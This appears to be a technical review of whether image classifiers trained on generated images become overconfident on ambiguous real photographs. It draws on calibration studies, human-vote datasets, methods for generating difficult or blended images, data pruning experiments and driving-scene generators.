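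Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained one classifier on images from SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. It correctly classified 99.2% of new images from that generator but only 10.3% of ImageNet photographs. They didn't report its confidence, but it would have to average about 10% on the photographs to be calibrated, so it is probably very overconfident. Most ImageNet photographs are clear, so most of that overconfidence would be on images that people can easily recognize.

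Singh and colleagues report an ECE of 28% for a ViT-B trained on 16 million images generated from bare class names, and 16% for one trained on the same number generated from detailed captions. Captions produce more varied images, but the lower ECE is only limited evidence that typical images harm calibration, because accuracy also rose, from 51% to 60%. If ECE and accuracy were measured on the same test set, and all the miscalibration is overconfidence, average confidence was about 79% with class names and 76% with captions. Higher accuracy would then account for three quarters of the improvement in ECE.

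Their results table doesn't list the test set for these ECE figures. The 28% figure may include harder pictures, because an ECE that high on ordinary ImageNet photographs would be hard to reconcile with the finding that synthetic-trained models are mostly well calibrated on them.

The same uncertainty applies to a more informative comparison, in which CLIP models of the same design learned from equal numbers of images:

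| Training images | ECE, photographs | ECE, generated images | ECE, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| 128 million | 19% | 20% | 13% |
| 256 million | 16% | 17% | 11% |
| 371 million | 14% | 16% | 11% |

The models trained on generated images were 8 to 11 points less accurate, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was only 1 to 3 points higher. If that error is mostly overconfidence, these models must also have been less confident, which is evidence against a large, general increase in overconfidence. Models trained on a mixture of generated images and photographs had the lowest ECE at every size, lower even than models trained on photographs alone. That is hard to explain if every generated image makes a model more overconfident. However, these were CLIP models, which learn from captions instead of class labels, so the result may not apply to ordinary classifiers.

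### Medical scans

*Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* examines calibration on tasks where overconfidence could do harm. The researchers prompted Nano Banana, Google's general-purpose image generator, for 300 chest X-rays, half healthy and half showing pneumonia. They used 220 to train a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and kept the rest to check it. They trained a second network of the same design on an equal number of real X-rays.

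The synthetic-trained network separated sick from healthy patients almost perfectly on generated X-rays that were not used in training, with an AUROC of 0.994. It scored 0.79 and 0.88 on two collections of real X-rays, compared with 0.85 and 0.91 for the other network, and neither difference was statistically significant. Sick and healthy patients were evidently easier to tell apart in generated X-rays than in real ones, which is an assumption of the typical-image argument.

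To check calibration, the researchers plotted how often patients had the disease against the risk each model predicted. The synthetic-trained models came closer to perfect calibration for pneumonia and kidney stones but tended to overestimate risk elsewhere. The advantage for pneumonia held on only one of the two X-ray collections; on the other, models trained on real images were better calibrated. The synthetic-trained models were also less well calibrated over parts of the risk range in two collections of eye photographs.

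Part of the tendency to overestimate risk may have nothing to do with the look of the generated images. Half the training images showed disease, while the share in the real collections was often much lower:

| Real test collection | Share with the disease |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia, first collection | 73% |
| Pneumonia, second collection | 40% |
| Kidney stones | 21% |
| Retinal detachment, public collection | 11% |
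| Retinal detachment, private collection | 21% |

Suppose a scan shows a sign that is equally common in sick and healthy eyes. A perfect model trained on equal numbers of each will give it a 50% risk, but the correct figure in the public eye collection is 11%. The model would overestimate risk even if every generated image were flawless. Balanced training can't explain the differences on X-rays and kidney scans, because the comparison networks also learned from balanced sets, and it doesn't fit the good result on kidney stones. The comparison on eye photographs was with VisionFM, a much larger model trained on eye images, so that gap may be due to differences between the models rather than their training images.

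The X-ray test also left out many scans that might have been difficult. From the second pneumonia collection, the researchers kept only normal scans and scans with opacity, the cloudy area that suggests pneumonia. They excluded all scans labeled abnormal but without opacity. They warn that opacity can have other causes, so some of the remaining labels may be wrong. The study is evidence that training on generated images doesn't always damage calibration, but the researchers didn't sort scans by how much doctors would disagree about them.

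### How an average hides ambiguous photographs

ECE on a whole test set is a weak test of the argument because ambiguous photographs are rare. With the confidence of 0.95 and accuracy of 0.60 used earlier, even a 5% share of ambiguous photographs would add at most 1.75 percentage points to ECE. The gaps between the CLIP models trained on photographs and those trained on generated images are about that size, so a severe problem with ambiguous photographs could produce differences that small, or none at all. ECE groups predictions by confidence, so clear photographs can offset ambiguous ones in the same group. If the model also has confidence 0.95 on the other 95% of the photographs and gets 96.8% of them right, overall accuracy is about 95% and ECE is almost zero.

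*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy on average over many inputs, from a stricter requirement that the probabilities for each input match the shares of people who would choose each label. For example, suppose a model always gives confidence 0.8, and everyone agrees with its answers on half the pictures while 60% of people agree on the other half. The model is calibrated, but it is overconfident by 20 points on every ambiguous picture and underconfident by 20 points on every clear one.

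### Comparing predictions with votes

To check the stricter requirement, researchers need many labels for each picture. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected them for CIFAR-10H, which Aitchison later used for training. They paid 2,571 people to sort 200 photographs each into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which produced 511,400 labels, and mixed in obvious pictures to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, since people make so few mistakes on sharp pictures of distinct objects that a modest number of labels would reveal little.

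One way to score a model is to compute its cross-entropy loss against the vote shares. Even a perfect prediction leaves some loss when people disagree, so some researchers subtract that amount. The remainder, called the KL divergence, is 0 for a perfect prediction. If people split 60:40 on a picture and the model gives the majority label a probability of 0.95, the KL divergence is 0.56.

Peterson and colleagues showed how much the choice of labels matters. A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 had a loss of 0.15 against the official labels but 0.61 against the votes. They then trained it further on CIFAR-10H photographs, with different kinds of label:

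| Labels in further training | Loss against official labels | Loss against votes |
|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Vote shares | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| One-hot labels sampled from the votes | 0.16 | 0.31 |

A developer who looked only at the official labels would have chosen the first network, even though it matched human opinion much worse than the other two. The last row also supports the earlier point that a network can learn ambiguity from one-hot labels if they occur in the right proportions.

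Other researchers compare confidence directly with the share of people who chose the model's answer, as Tao and colleagues did. They tried temperature scaling and a correction that adjusted confidence separately for each photograph, using the network's own outputs to estimate how uncertain the network was. The per-photograph correction left an ECE of 4.4% against the votes, no better than the 4.3% from temperature scaling. They think a network's uncertainty is only weakly related to disagreement among people. A synthetic-trained model could therefore show low confidence on photographs that are hard for it to classify but still be overconfident on those people disagree about.

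### Limits of the votes

Votes are an imperfect estimate of the true class probabilities. With 51 voters and a true share of 60%, chance typically moves the observed share by about seven percentage points. Averaging over a hundred such photographs reduces this error to less than one point, so CIFAR-10H is better for comparing groups of photographs than for judging a single one. Voters can also share a mistake, such as taking a young deer for a horse, which splits the vote even though an expert could identify the animal. Peterson and colleagues asked people to answer quickly as well as accurately, which may have added careless clicks.

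Much of the annotator disagreement in CIFAR-10H probably comes from low resolution. The dataset is therefore a fair stand-in for images of a cyclist a dozen pixels tall, but a poor one for images of a person pushing a bicycle across a junction in full view, where the ambiguity doesn't come from resolution.

ImageNet has larger photographs and more classes, but its votes are less complete. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled its 50,000 validation photographs. Five people assessed each proposed label, and the researchers combined their answers into a single decision to keep or drop it. They kept 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs and discarded the 3,163 photographs that had no labels left, some of which may have been among the most ambiguous. Two labels also don't necessarily reflect doubt about one object, because a photograph may clearly show two objects, such as a keyboard and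 a mouse.

*Plex* (2022) converted the relabelling project's raw human answers into vote shares, in a version called ImageNet ReaL-H. The project had not shown people any photograph on which a set of models all agreed with the original label, so those photographs have no answers, and ReaL-H treats their labels as certain. This is a serious gap for the present question because if those models were all overconfident in the original label of an ambiguous photograph, nobody checked it, and a new model would get the best score by being overconfident too.

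Models can also rank differently on the two sets of votes. In *Plex*, the model of that name had the lowest KL divergence on ReaL-H apart from an ensemble that needs more compute, yet it did worse than some simpler models on CIFAR-10H. A claim about confidence on ambiguous photographs would be more convincing if it held on both sets. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) uses both and separates ImageNet photographs on which people agreed from those on which they disagreed strongly, so the sorting needed to test such a claim is already possible.

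### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have scored a synthetic-trained model against many human votes per photograph. The closest recent work is *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which compares ordinary classifiers with networks that learn both to classify and to generate images. It tests them on CIFAR-10H, but all the models learned from real CIFAR-10 photographs.

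Researchers could test this with little effort by rerunning Yamaguchi and Fukuda's classifiers, which were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs that a generator had rebuilt to different degrees, and comparing their confidence with the human votes in CIFAR-10H. CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous photographs, and the generator used no guidance, so a null result wouldn't rule out an effect in guided text-to-image generators. If overconfidence grew as the generator contributed more to the images, that would be the first direct evidence for the whole chain from typical-looking generated images to overconfidence on ambiguous real ones.

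Such a comparison would have to separate wrong answers from overconfident ones. If people split 60:40 between "cat" and "dog", a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.95 exceeds that label's vote share by 35 points. A model that answers "frog" with confidence 0.5 is less confident but exceeds the vote share by 50 points, because nobody voted for "frog". Synthetic-trained models make more mistakes like the second, so researchers should also report results for the photographs on which both models choose the most popular label.

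Clear photographs can serve as the control here too, since the typical-image argument predicts a larger difference between the models on ambiguous photographs. A model can hardly be overconfident on the clear photographs it classifies correctly, because almost everyone agrees with its answer, so the control has to include the ones it gets wrong.

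## Whether adding difficult images repairs confidence

If a model is overconfident because its training data lacks difficult images, adding them should reduce the overconfidence, and removing them from a real dataset should increase it. Researchers have tried both, usually for other reasons, and their experiments come closest to testing the cause directly. But nearly all of these experiments used ordinary test data, where ambiguous inputs are rare.

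If default sampling causes the overconfidence, developers could fix it by adding difficult images from the generators they already have. Prompts that name one class, a guidance scale above 1 and one-hot labels all work against pictures that fall between classes, but generators may still be able to produce such pictures. Detailed captions already recover some of the variety that bare class names lose. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2019), in *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration*, point out that random sampling has almost no chance of producing an image close to a class boundary, so a developer has to search for one.

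Even if adding difficult images lowers expected calibration error (ECE), that doesn't confirm that typical-looking images caused the overconfidence. Temperature scaling also lowers ECE, and it adds no images. To find the cause, we need experiments that change the images, the labels and the loss separately.

### Blending two classes in one image

Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, came close to doing this. Their method, Calibration-aware Semantic Mixing, adds generated images that blend two classes to an ordinary set of photographs. It works as follows:

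1. Draw one grid of random noise and choose two classes, such as wolf and fox.
2. Run the generator from that same noise several times, once for each class and again with mixed conditions such as 0.7 wolf and 0.3 fox. The shared noise fixes the layout, so the animal keeps its pose while it changes from fox to wolf.
3. Give each image a soft label that reflects how it turned out, which may differ from the mixture requested.
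4. Train the classifier on the photographs with cross-entropy loss and on the generated images with squared-error loss.

The third step is necessary because the generator learned from pictures with one-hot labels. An even mixture of conditions may produce something that is plainly a fox. To correct the label, the researchers convert the image into CLIP features and measure its position u on the line between the average fox (u = 0) and the average wolf (u = 1). The corrected label is then

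probability of wolf = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(u − 0.5)))

where s controls how sharp the labels are. The researchers chose s with the help of validation photographs. For CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, they settled on 2.3. At that value, an image exactly at the wolf average gets a label of only 0.76 wolf. The correction therefore softens labels even on images that aren't ambiguous.

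The squared-error loss addresses pairs of images that the network can barely distinguish. Suppose one image is labeled 0.9 wolf and the other 0.6 wolf, and the network's outputs for them can differ by at most 0.15. Cross-entropy is lowest at outputs of about 0.84 and 0.69, which are 6 percentage points too low for the clearer image and 9 points too high for the more ambiguous one. Squared error is lowest at 0.825 and 0.675, which are each off by 7.5 points. Luo and colleagues prove that squared error always splits the error evenly between the two images. In this example, the choice of loss changes the network's confidence by less than two points.

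### Which part did the work

The researchers swapped parts of the method in and out on CIFAR-100:

| Added images | Labels on added images | Loss on added images | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.5% | 12.94% | 2.63% |
| Ordinary generated images | One-hot | Squared error | 79.2% | 10.84% | 2.48% |
| Overlaid photographs | Mixing ratio | Cross-entropy | 78.5% | 8.68% | 2.14% |
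| Overlaid photographs | Mixing ratio | Squared error | 78.9% | 2.49% | 2.49% |
| Blended classes | Mixing ratio | Squared error | 78.9% | 5.20% | 3.33% |
| Blended classes | Corrected | Cross-entropy | 78.9% | 2.47% | 2.47% |
| Blended classes | Corrected | Squared error | 78.8% | 1.29% | 1.29% |

The first row seems to come from the larger ResNet-101, although the caption gives ResNet-50 for the whole comparison. The researchers report the same figures, 77.5% and 12.94%, for ResNet-101 elsewhere, and their ResNet-50 had an ECE of 13.59% without added images. The discrepancy is too small to affect what follows.

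Ordinary generated images with one-hot labels lowered ECE by two or three points. ECE should have risen if every typical image made a classifier more overconfident. But this network also trained on all the CIFAR-100 photographs, so the result is only weak evidence about a model trained only on generated images.

The results with overlaid photographs are harder to reconcile with the view that realistic ambiguity is what helps. Mixup, an older technique, lays one photograph over another like a double exposure and mixes their labels in the same proportions. The images look nothing like a real animal that could be a wolf or a fox. Yet with squared-error loss, they reduced ECE to 2.49%, achieving about nine tenths of the full method's improvement.

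With cross-entropy, blended classes did much better than overlaid photographs, at 2.47% against 8.68%. More realistic images may explain part of that gap, but the labels also differed. On CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues found that raising s made the classifier more overconfident and lowering it made the classifier more underconfident. Tuning s on validation photographs therefore partly sets the model's overall confidence, and the overlaid photographs had no equivalent setting.

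Temperature scaling alone reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the network trained without added images from 12.94% to 2.63%. Most of its error was therefore general overconfidence that a single number could correct. After the same scaling, the network trained on blended images without corrected labels had a higher ECE, 3.33%. When the researchers held the amount of training constant on CIFAR-10, their method had an ECE of 0.91%, compared with 0.76% for a rival that added no images.

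The original overconfidence came from training on photographs with one-hot labels, so the experiment supports the explanation that networks fit such labels too closely at least as well as it supports the one about typical-looking images. It also doesn't measure overconfidence on ambiguous images, such as scenes at dusk, because all the ECE figures come from ordinary test images with one label each, not from human votes. Suitable test sets exist, at least for simple images. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses two collections of generated digits that are ambiguous by design, and includes human labels for selected digits.

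### Walking along a class boundary

OMADA, an older method from Patel and colleagues, produces in-between images differently, using a type of generator that predates diffusion models. An encoder compresses each picture into a short code, and a decoder turns codes back into pictures. A small classifier learns to predict the class from the code.

To make an ambiguous digit, the method starts from the code of a training image, such as a handwritten 0, and changes it in small steps that make "1" more probable. Passing through the region of a third digit would lower that probability, so the path mostly runs through the empty space between classes. The decoder turns points along the path into pictures, and the small classifier's probabilities at each point are used as soft labels. If a picture halfway between 0 and 1 starts to resemble an 8, its label can also give some probability to 8, which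 Mixup's labels cannot do.

The researchers filled half of each training batch with these images and half with real ones. They tested four network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers. OMADA gave better calibration than standard training, Mixup and several other training methods on every dataset, and it also raised accuracy. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling of an ordinary network mostly beat OMADA alone. On CIFAR-100, OMADA did about as well as temperature scaling and often better.

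This is somewhat better evidence that boundary images help than the CIFAR-100 comparison above, because OMADA beat Mixup consistently. But here too, the networks were trained on photographs and tested on ordinary images.

### Generating what the classifier finds hard

Other methods generate difficult images without deliberately blending classes. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers entirely on generated images and used each classifier's uncertainty to guide the generator. They first trained on an ordinary generated set until accuracy on real validation photographs stopped improving. They then generated more images, adding a term to each denoising step that pushed the image towards higher entropy in the classifier's output. They resumed training on the enlarged set and repeated the cycle.

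Early in training, the extra school buses had odd colours or were nearly grey. Later ones had unusual shapes and appeared from unusual angles. The researchers also found that images were hardest for the classifier when they entered the training set. The same images would have been easier at an earlier stage, so a developer can't simply pick a fixed set of hard images in advance.

A classifier trained on 9.1 million images from this process correctly classified 55.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 13.4% of the harder ones in ImageNet-A. One trained on 64 million images generated in the usual way scored 54.0% and 9.4%. The gain was proportionally much larger on the hard photographs, which supports the view that default sampling underuses the generator. A classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs still did far better, scoring 82.6% and 29.4%.

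Askari-Hemmat and colleagues reported these gains in accuracy but didn't report calibration. A four-point gain in accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy only if average confidence rises by less than four points. Training on images that the classifier labels with low confidence might well keep its confidence lower, but someone would have to measure that.

Their theory doesn't cover ambiguity either. It shows that a simple classifier learns faster from examples near the boundary, but it assumes that a fixed rule assigns every example one correct label, so examples near the boundary can be hard to classify but never ambiguous.

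Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Synthesis with Difficulty Controlled Diffusion Model*, measured difficulty directly. They scored each image as 1 minus the probability that a photograph-trained classifier gave to its labelled class. They then adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and found that about 80% of its images scored below 0.1. Only about 16% fell between 0.1 and 0.5. (Most photographs of these classes are easy as well, so the 80% figure alone doesn't show that the generator made them easier.)

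To see which images were useful, they added equal numbers from each range to the photographs:

| Added images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0% |
| Easy (difficulty below 0.1) | 93.6% |
| Moderate (0.1 to 0.5) | 94.2% |
| Extreme (0.5 or more) | 92.0% |

Moderately difficult images helped most, while extremely difficult ones did harm. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues saw the same pattern when they selected increasingly uncertain images, and they suspect that outliers caused the harm. An extreme score means that the classifier gives the labelled class a probability of half or less, so many of these images may not show that class.

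Wang and colleagues then trained a generator that takes a difficulty score as an extra input. On a set of 200 bird species, adding its images raised accuracy from 81.9% to 85.3%, compared with 83.5% for images from a generator without that control. Given only a class label and a difficulty score, with no text prompt, the generator produced easy garbage trucks in plain view against clean backgrounds and hard ones in crowded scenes. Some of the hard images no longer showed the intended class. The researchers measured accuracy, not calibration, and their difficulty score doesn't distinguish between hard, ambiguous and mislabelled images if the classifier is equally doubtful about each.

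### Rare images need not be ambiguous

A third group of methods aims for images that a generator seldom produces. In *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026) reversed the usual guidance from a separate classifier, so that it pushed each picture away from the most recognisable examples of its class. To keep the picture coherent, a second term pulled it back towards the class, using the generator's current estimate of the finished image. This raised recall on small ImageNet pictures, and a stronger push raised it further but made the pictures less realistic.

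The ideal guidance formula suggests that reversed guidance, which pushes away from the class, would lower the power from 1 in ordinary sampling to 0.5 at a strength of 0.5. The dusk shape would then appear under "cyclist" and "pedestrian" in a ratio of 55 to 45 instead of 60 to 40, making a perfect learner slightly underconfident. The second term has the opposite effect, so the labels could change very little overall. Singh, Verma and Ojha evaluated only the images and didn't train a classifier on them.

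A diffusion generator can act as a classifier by checking which class name best helps it remove noise from a picture. Such classifiers do worse on unusual pictures than on common ones. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding the generator for producing unusual pictures improved its classification in tests on five datasets, which suggests that the weakness isn't permanent. The improvement is again in recognition, so it is more relevant to hard inputs than to ambiguous ones.

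Rarity also depends on the generator's training data. In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) note that a dog on a white background may be rare in one training set but is not unusual in the world. They steer the generator with a separate network that has broader visual knowledge, and obtain pictures such as stealth aircraft. These are rare in the world too, but a stealth aircraft is easy to tell from a bird. A developer could fill a training set with such pictures and still have none that well-informed observers would disagree about.

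### Ambiguous images with one-hot labels

Each ambiguous image added to the training set also needs a label. As with photographs, one-hot labels are harmless only if they occur in the right proportions. If equal numbers of dusk shapes were labeled "cyclist" and "pedestrian", a perfect learner would learn a probability of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.60. If only the "cyclist" prompt produces these shapes, adding them can do more harm than leaving them out, because the model learns to be certain that they are cyclists. A model that has seen no such images may, by luck, be reasonably unsure.

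Guiding generation toward high-entropy images doesn't solve this. In the ideal formula, the entropy guidance multiplies each image's frequency by a factor that depends on the image but not on the prompt, so the factor cancels when we compare labels for the same image. The guidance scale still sharpens the label proportions. At γ = 3, the scale Askari-Hemmat and colleagues used in their comparison with earlier work, the dusk shape would be labeled "cyclist" 77% of the time if the class constants are equal. Their method could close a gap between classes, but it would also produce many more dusk shapes with these sharpened proportions, so the classifier would learn the wrong probability more reliably.

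Patel and colleagues ran a direct test of one-hot labels. They kept OMADA's images but replaced each soft label with its most probable class, or with equal probabilities for all ten classes. They also tried a version that favours images with the most divided labels. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs, using groups with equal numbers of predictions:

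| Added images and labels | DenseNet: gap | DenseNet: accuracy | Wide ResNet: gap | Wide ResNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 92.8% | 3.4% | 91.6% |
| Whole path, soft labels | 1.4% | 94.5% | 2.1% | 95.8% |
| Whole path, one-hot labels | 0.6% | 93.7% | 1.7% | 95.2% |
| Whole path, equal probabilities | 2.6% | 93.9% | 2.7% | 95.4% |
| Mostly divided images, soft labels | 2.7% | 95.0% | 2.1% | 96.0% |
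| Mostly divided images, one-hot labels | 2.8% | 94.3% | 2.2% | 95.9% |

One-hot labels improved calibration when the images came from the whole path, and made it only slightly worse when most images were ambiguous. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that ambiguous images may improve confidence even without soft labels.

One possible explanation is that the path crosses the boundary. Pictures just before the crossing have one label and pictures just after it have the other, so a network that can't tell them apart will learn to predict an intermediate probability. If it confuses all the pictures whose true cyclist probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, half of them will be labelled "cyclist", and it will learn to predict 0.5, which is right on average. But if it can pick out the pictures between 0.55 and 0.65, all of those are labelled "cyclist", and it will learn to predict "cyclist"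 with certainty. One-hot labels are therefore safer when the developer generates pictures on both sides of the boundary, and more dangerous when the network can distinguish pictures with similar probabilities.

CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous photographs, so the test doesn't show that one-hot labels are safe on them. With DenseNet, one-hot labels lowered the AUROC for recognising unfamiliar images from 0.925 to 0.891 for the whole path and from 0.974 to 0.912 for the mostly divided images.

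Bad soft labels can be worse than one-hot labels. When Luo and colleagues labeled their blended images directly with CLIP's probabilities, spread over all 100 classes, accuracy fell to 66.6% and ECE rose to 52.8%. Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati's proposal to give boundary images soft labels is reasonable, but it requires a better source of probabilities than the model being repaired.

### Taking difficult examples away

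In the reverse experiment, a researcher removes difficult or disputed examples from a real dataset, trains a model on the rest, and checks whether it becomes more overconfident. If it does, the missing examples are probably the cause, because the training data contains no generated images whose unrealistic textures or other artifacts could explain the change.

Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, did the first part of this with street photographs from the EuroCity Persons dataset. They scored each labelled object by how far annotators would disagree on whether it was a human being, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split. The score also rises when annotators say they can't tell. Most objects had no annotator votes, so they estimated the votes with a trained model. They then removed objects that scored 0.65 or more, where between about a third and two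 thirds of definite answers would be "yes", and trained a pedestrian detector on the rest.

After ambiguous examples were pruned, the detector made fewer false detections but missed slightly more people. Its score improved overall, but not on heavily occluded pedestrians. Ambiguity and occlusion are correlated in this dataset, so the pruning removed a disproportionate number of occluded people, leaving the detector fewer to learn from.

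The drop in false detections after ambiguous examples were removed can be reconciled with the typical-image argument, because the original dataset gives each object one certain label, however doubtful it looks. A detector trained on vague upright shapes all labelled "pedestrian" learns to report pedestrians wherever it sees such shapes. Schwirten and colleagues inspected the errors and found that ambiguous training examples had contributed to false detections. This is the clearest evidence from photographs that ambiguous images with one-hot labels can do harm, although the researchers scored detections and not calibration.

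Accuracy is a poor measure of what a developer loses by pruning a training set. *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty* (2023) describes removing a quarter of ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images. Many of the hard images that the method discarded looked mislabelled or confusing, while the hard ones it kept were recognisable. A network trained on the remainder lost 0.13 points of accuracy on the usual ImageNet test and gained 0.07 on the relabelled version. These figures don't show whether the discarded images had been limiting the network's confidence.

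The experiment that did measure calibration, in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026), used text from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one disputed pair, the first sentence describes people waiting at a light on bikes, and the second says they are riding to the gym.

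The researchers took 1,536 training pairs and deliberately mislabelled about 10%. They trained a language model with a method that caps the influence of any single example, and counted how often each pair hit the cap. Correctly left pairs that hit it more than 375 times in 10,000 steps, about 15% of the total, formed the difficult group. They then trained new models without the cap on different combinations:

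| Training pairs | Test accuracy | ECE | Direction of error | Predictions with confidence above 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, difficult and mislabelled | 77.6% | 7.0% | Underconfident | – |
| Clear and difficult | 80.4% | 3.2% | Close to calibrated | About 23% |
| Clear only | 81.5% | 5.7% | Overconfident | Over 53% |

Removing the difficult pairs more than doubled the share of very confident predictions and nearly doubled ECE. Accuracy also rose, so the overconfidence didn't come from poorer recognition, which is the usual objection when synthetic-trained models are compared with others. Gollapudi and colleagues explain that training on difficult examples penalises a model for confident mistakes, and that without them nothing limits its confidence.

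In models trained with the cap, removing the difficult pairs also raised ECE, from 12.0% to 14.9%, but barely changed accuracy. The cap already reduces the influence of difficult examples.

This experiment is the best available support for the link between missing difficult examples and overconfidence, but it is small. Removing the difficult pairs also shrank the training set by about a sixth, and a model can fit a smaller set more closely. The researchers didn't include a comparison with the same number of pairs removed at random, which would have separated the two effects. They identified difficult pairs by training behaviour rather than human disagreement, so the group mixes ambiguous pairs with naturally mislabelled ones. The training method is also unusual because it adjusts the model by trying small random changes and comparing the loss, without computing gradients.

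Removing the deliberately mislabelled pairs also raised confidence, but in this case it improved calibration because the model had been underconfident. Whether pruning helps or harms calibration therefore depends partly on the model's initial confidence.

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) proposes dropping training examples on which the network's confidence stays low, with the aim of making the network both confident and well calibrated. The method also adds a term to the training loss to improve calibration, so good results from the combination wouldn't show that dropping those examples is harmless.

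Repeating the SNLI experiment with photographs would require human votes on every training image, so that researchers could compare removing disputed images with removing images at random. CIFAR-10H has such votes, but people disagree about few of its images. Aitchison's random and high-agreement samples of galaxies would suit this experiment better, and they have about 50 votes per image.

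## What this means for vehicles and robots

In most of the experiments so far, a model had to name one object in one photograph, whereas a car's vision system has to find every road user in a crowded frame and give each one a class and a confidence. Developers also generate road scenes differently, usually by giving the generator a map, a set of boxes or a recorded video to follow. Much of the clutter and occlusion then comes from a real street, which weakens the claim that generated images leave out difficult views. The claim about overconfidence remains almost untested on roads, since most studies of generated driving data measure how many objects a detector finds without checking its confidence.

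### Class ambiguity on the road

Ambiguous road users do occur outside the laboratory. One night in March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's system had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
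|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

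Each time the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and had to predict her path without them. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The crash shows that a person with a bicycle may not clearly fit any of a system's classes, and that the class the system chooses can affect where it expects the person to go. The crash is not evidence about generated training images, because the classes came from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), not from a camera model.

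### Where the clutter comes from

A text-to-image generator with the prompt "cyclist" has to make up the rest of the picture, whereas a driving generator gets much of it as input. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe NVIDIA's system in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take a recorded drive with a detailed map and a labelled 3D box around each road user. Draw the lanes, signs and boxes as the car's camera would see them.
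2. Have a language model rewrite the caption for a different time of day or different weather, leaving the rest of the scene alone.
3. Generate a video that follows both the drawing and the new caption.
4. Have a vision-language model discard videos with obvious faults, such as objects that vanish.

If a van stood in front of a cyclist in the recording, their boxes also overlap in the drawing. A distant cyclist has a small box and should stay small. Each recorded drive produces seven variants, including fog, snow and night, and all should be as crowded as the original street.

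Other systems take even more from the recording. *FrozenDrive* (2026) describes a generator that also receives a depth map, which records only the nearest surface along each line of sight and so determines which objects hide others. *AutoAWG* (2026) changes the weather in existing driving videos. The world model that Waymo announced (2026) can convert ordinary dashcam footage into camera and lidar data. Engineers can also use it to place road users in a scene or generate a new scene from a written description.

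Waymo presents its model as a simulator for testing its driving system and gives no results for perception or confidence. If the simulated scenes were too clear, the tests would be too easy, but that alone wouldn't distort what the driving system had learned.

Generators depend heavily on these inputs. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) compares videos generated with and without boxes for the same recorded scenes. Without boxes, some road users were missing or in the wrong place, and adding the boxes corrected this in the examples shown.

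A recorded layout could also supply one-hot labels in the right proportions, unlike prompts that name one class at a time. Suppose the recordings contain 100 distant figures at dusk, 60 of them cyclists, and people labelled all 100 when they were close enough to recognise. A faithful generator would draw similar vague shapes in all 100 boxes, with 60 of them labelled "cyclist".

Guidance could still make fewer cyclists and pedestrians look ambiguous, even though the layout preserves how many there are. This would happen if the generator exaggerated the difference between a box labelled "cyclist" and the same box without a label, because the ideal formula would then apply inside the box.

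### What the layout leaves open

A layout of flat boxes doesn't specify which object is in front. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OccluRank* that generators given only such boxes may put the wrong object in front, merge two objects or mix up their features. A generator could therefore draw the half-hidden cyclist whole, in front of the van, and still match both boxes. The label would be correct, but the image would no longer show the difficult case of a partly hidden cyclist. *OccluRank* addresses this by adding a number to each box that gives its place in the front-to-back order.

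Boxes also don't indicate how visible an object is. One of NVIDIA's sample captions for fog describes parked cars with "their outlines barely visible", but how faint they look depends on the generator. If it draws the cars too clearly, the detector trains on few vague shapes.

The generator may also leave an object out of an image while its label stays in the dataset. Suppose 200 generated patches show only the side of a van, and 20 of them carry a label for a cyclist. The detector will learn to assign a 10% probability to a cyclist in such patches. That is correct if real cyclists are hidden behind vans that often. If the generator failed to draw them, the detector will overestimate the chance that a cyclist is there, which is the opposite of the error that typical images are supposed to cause.

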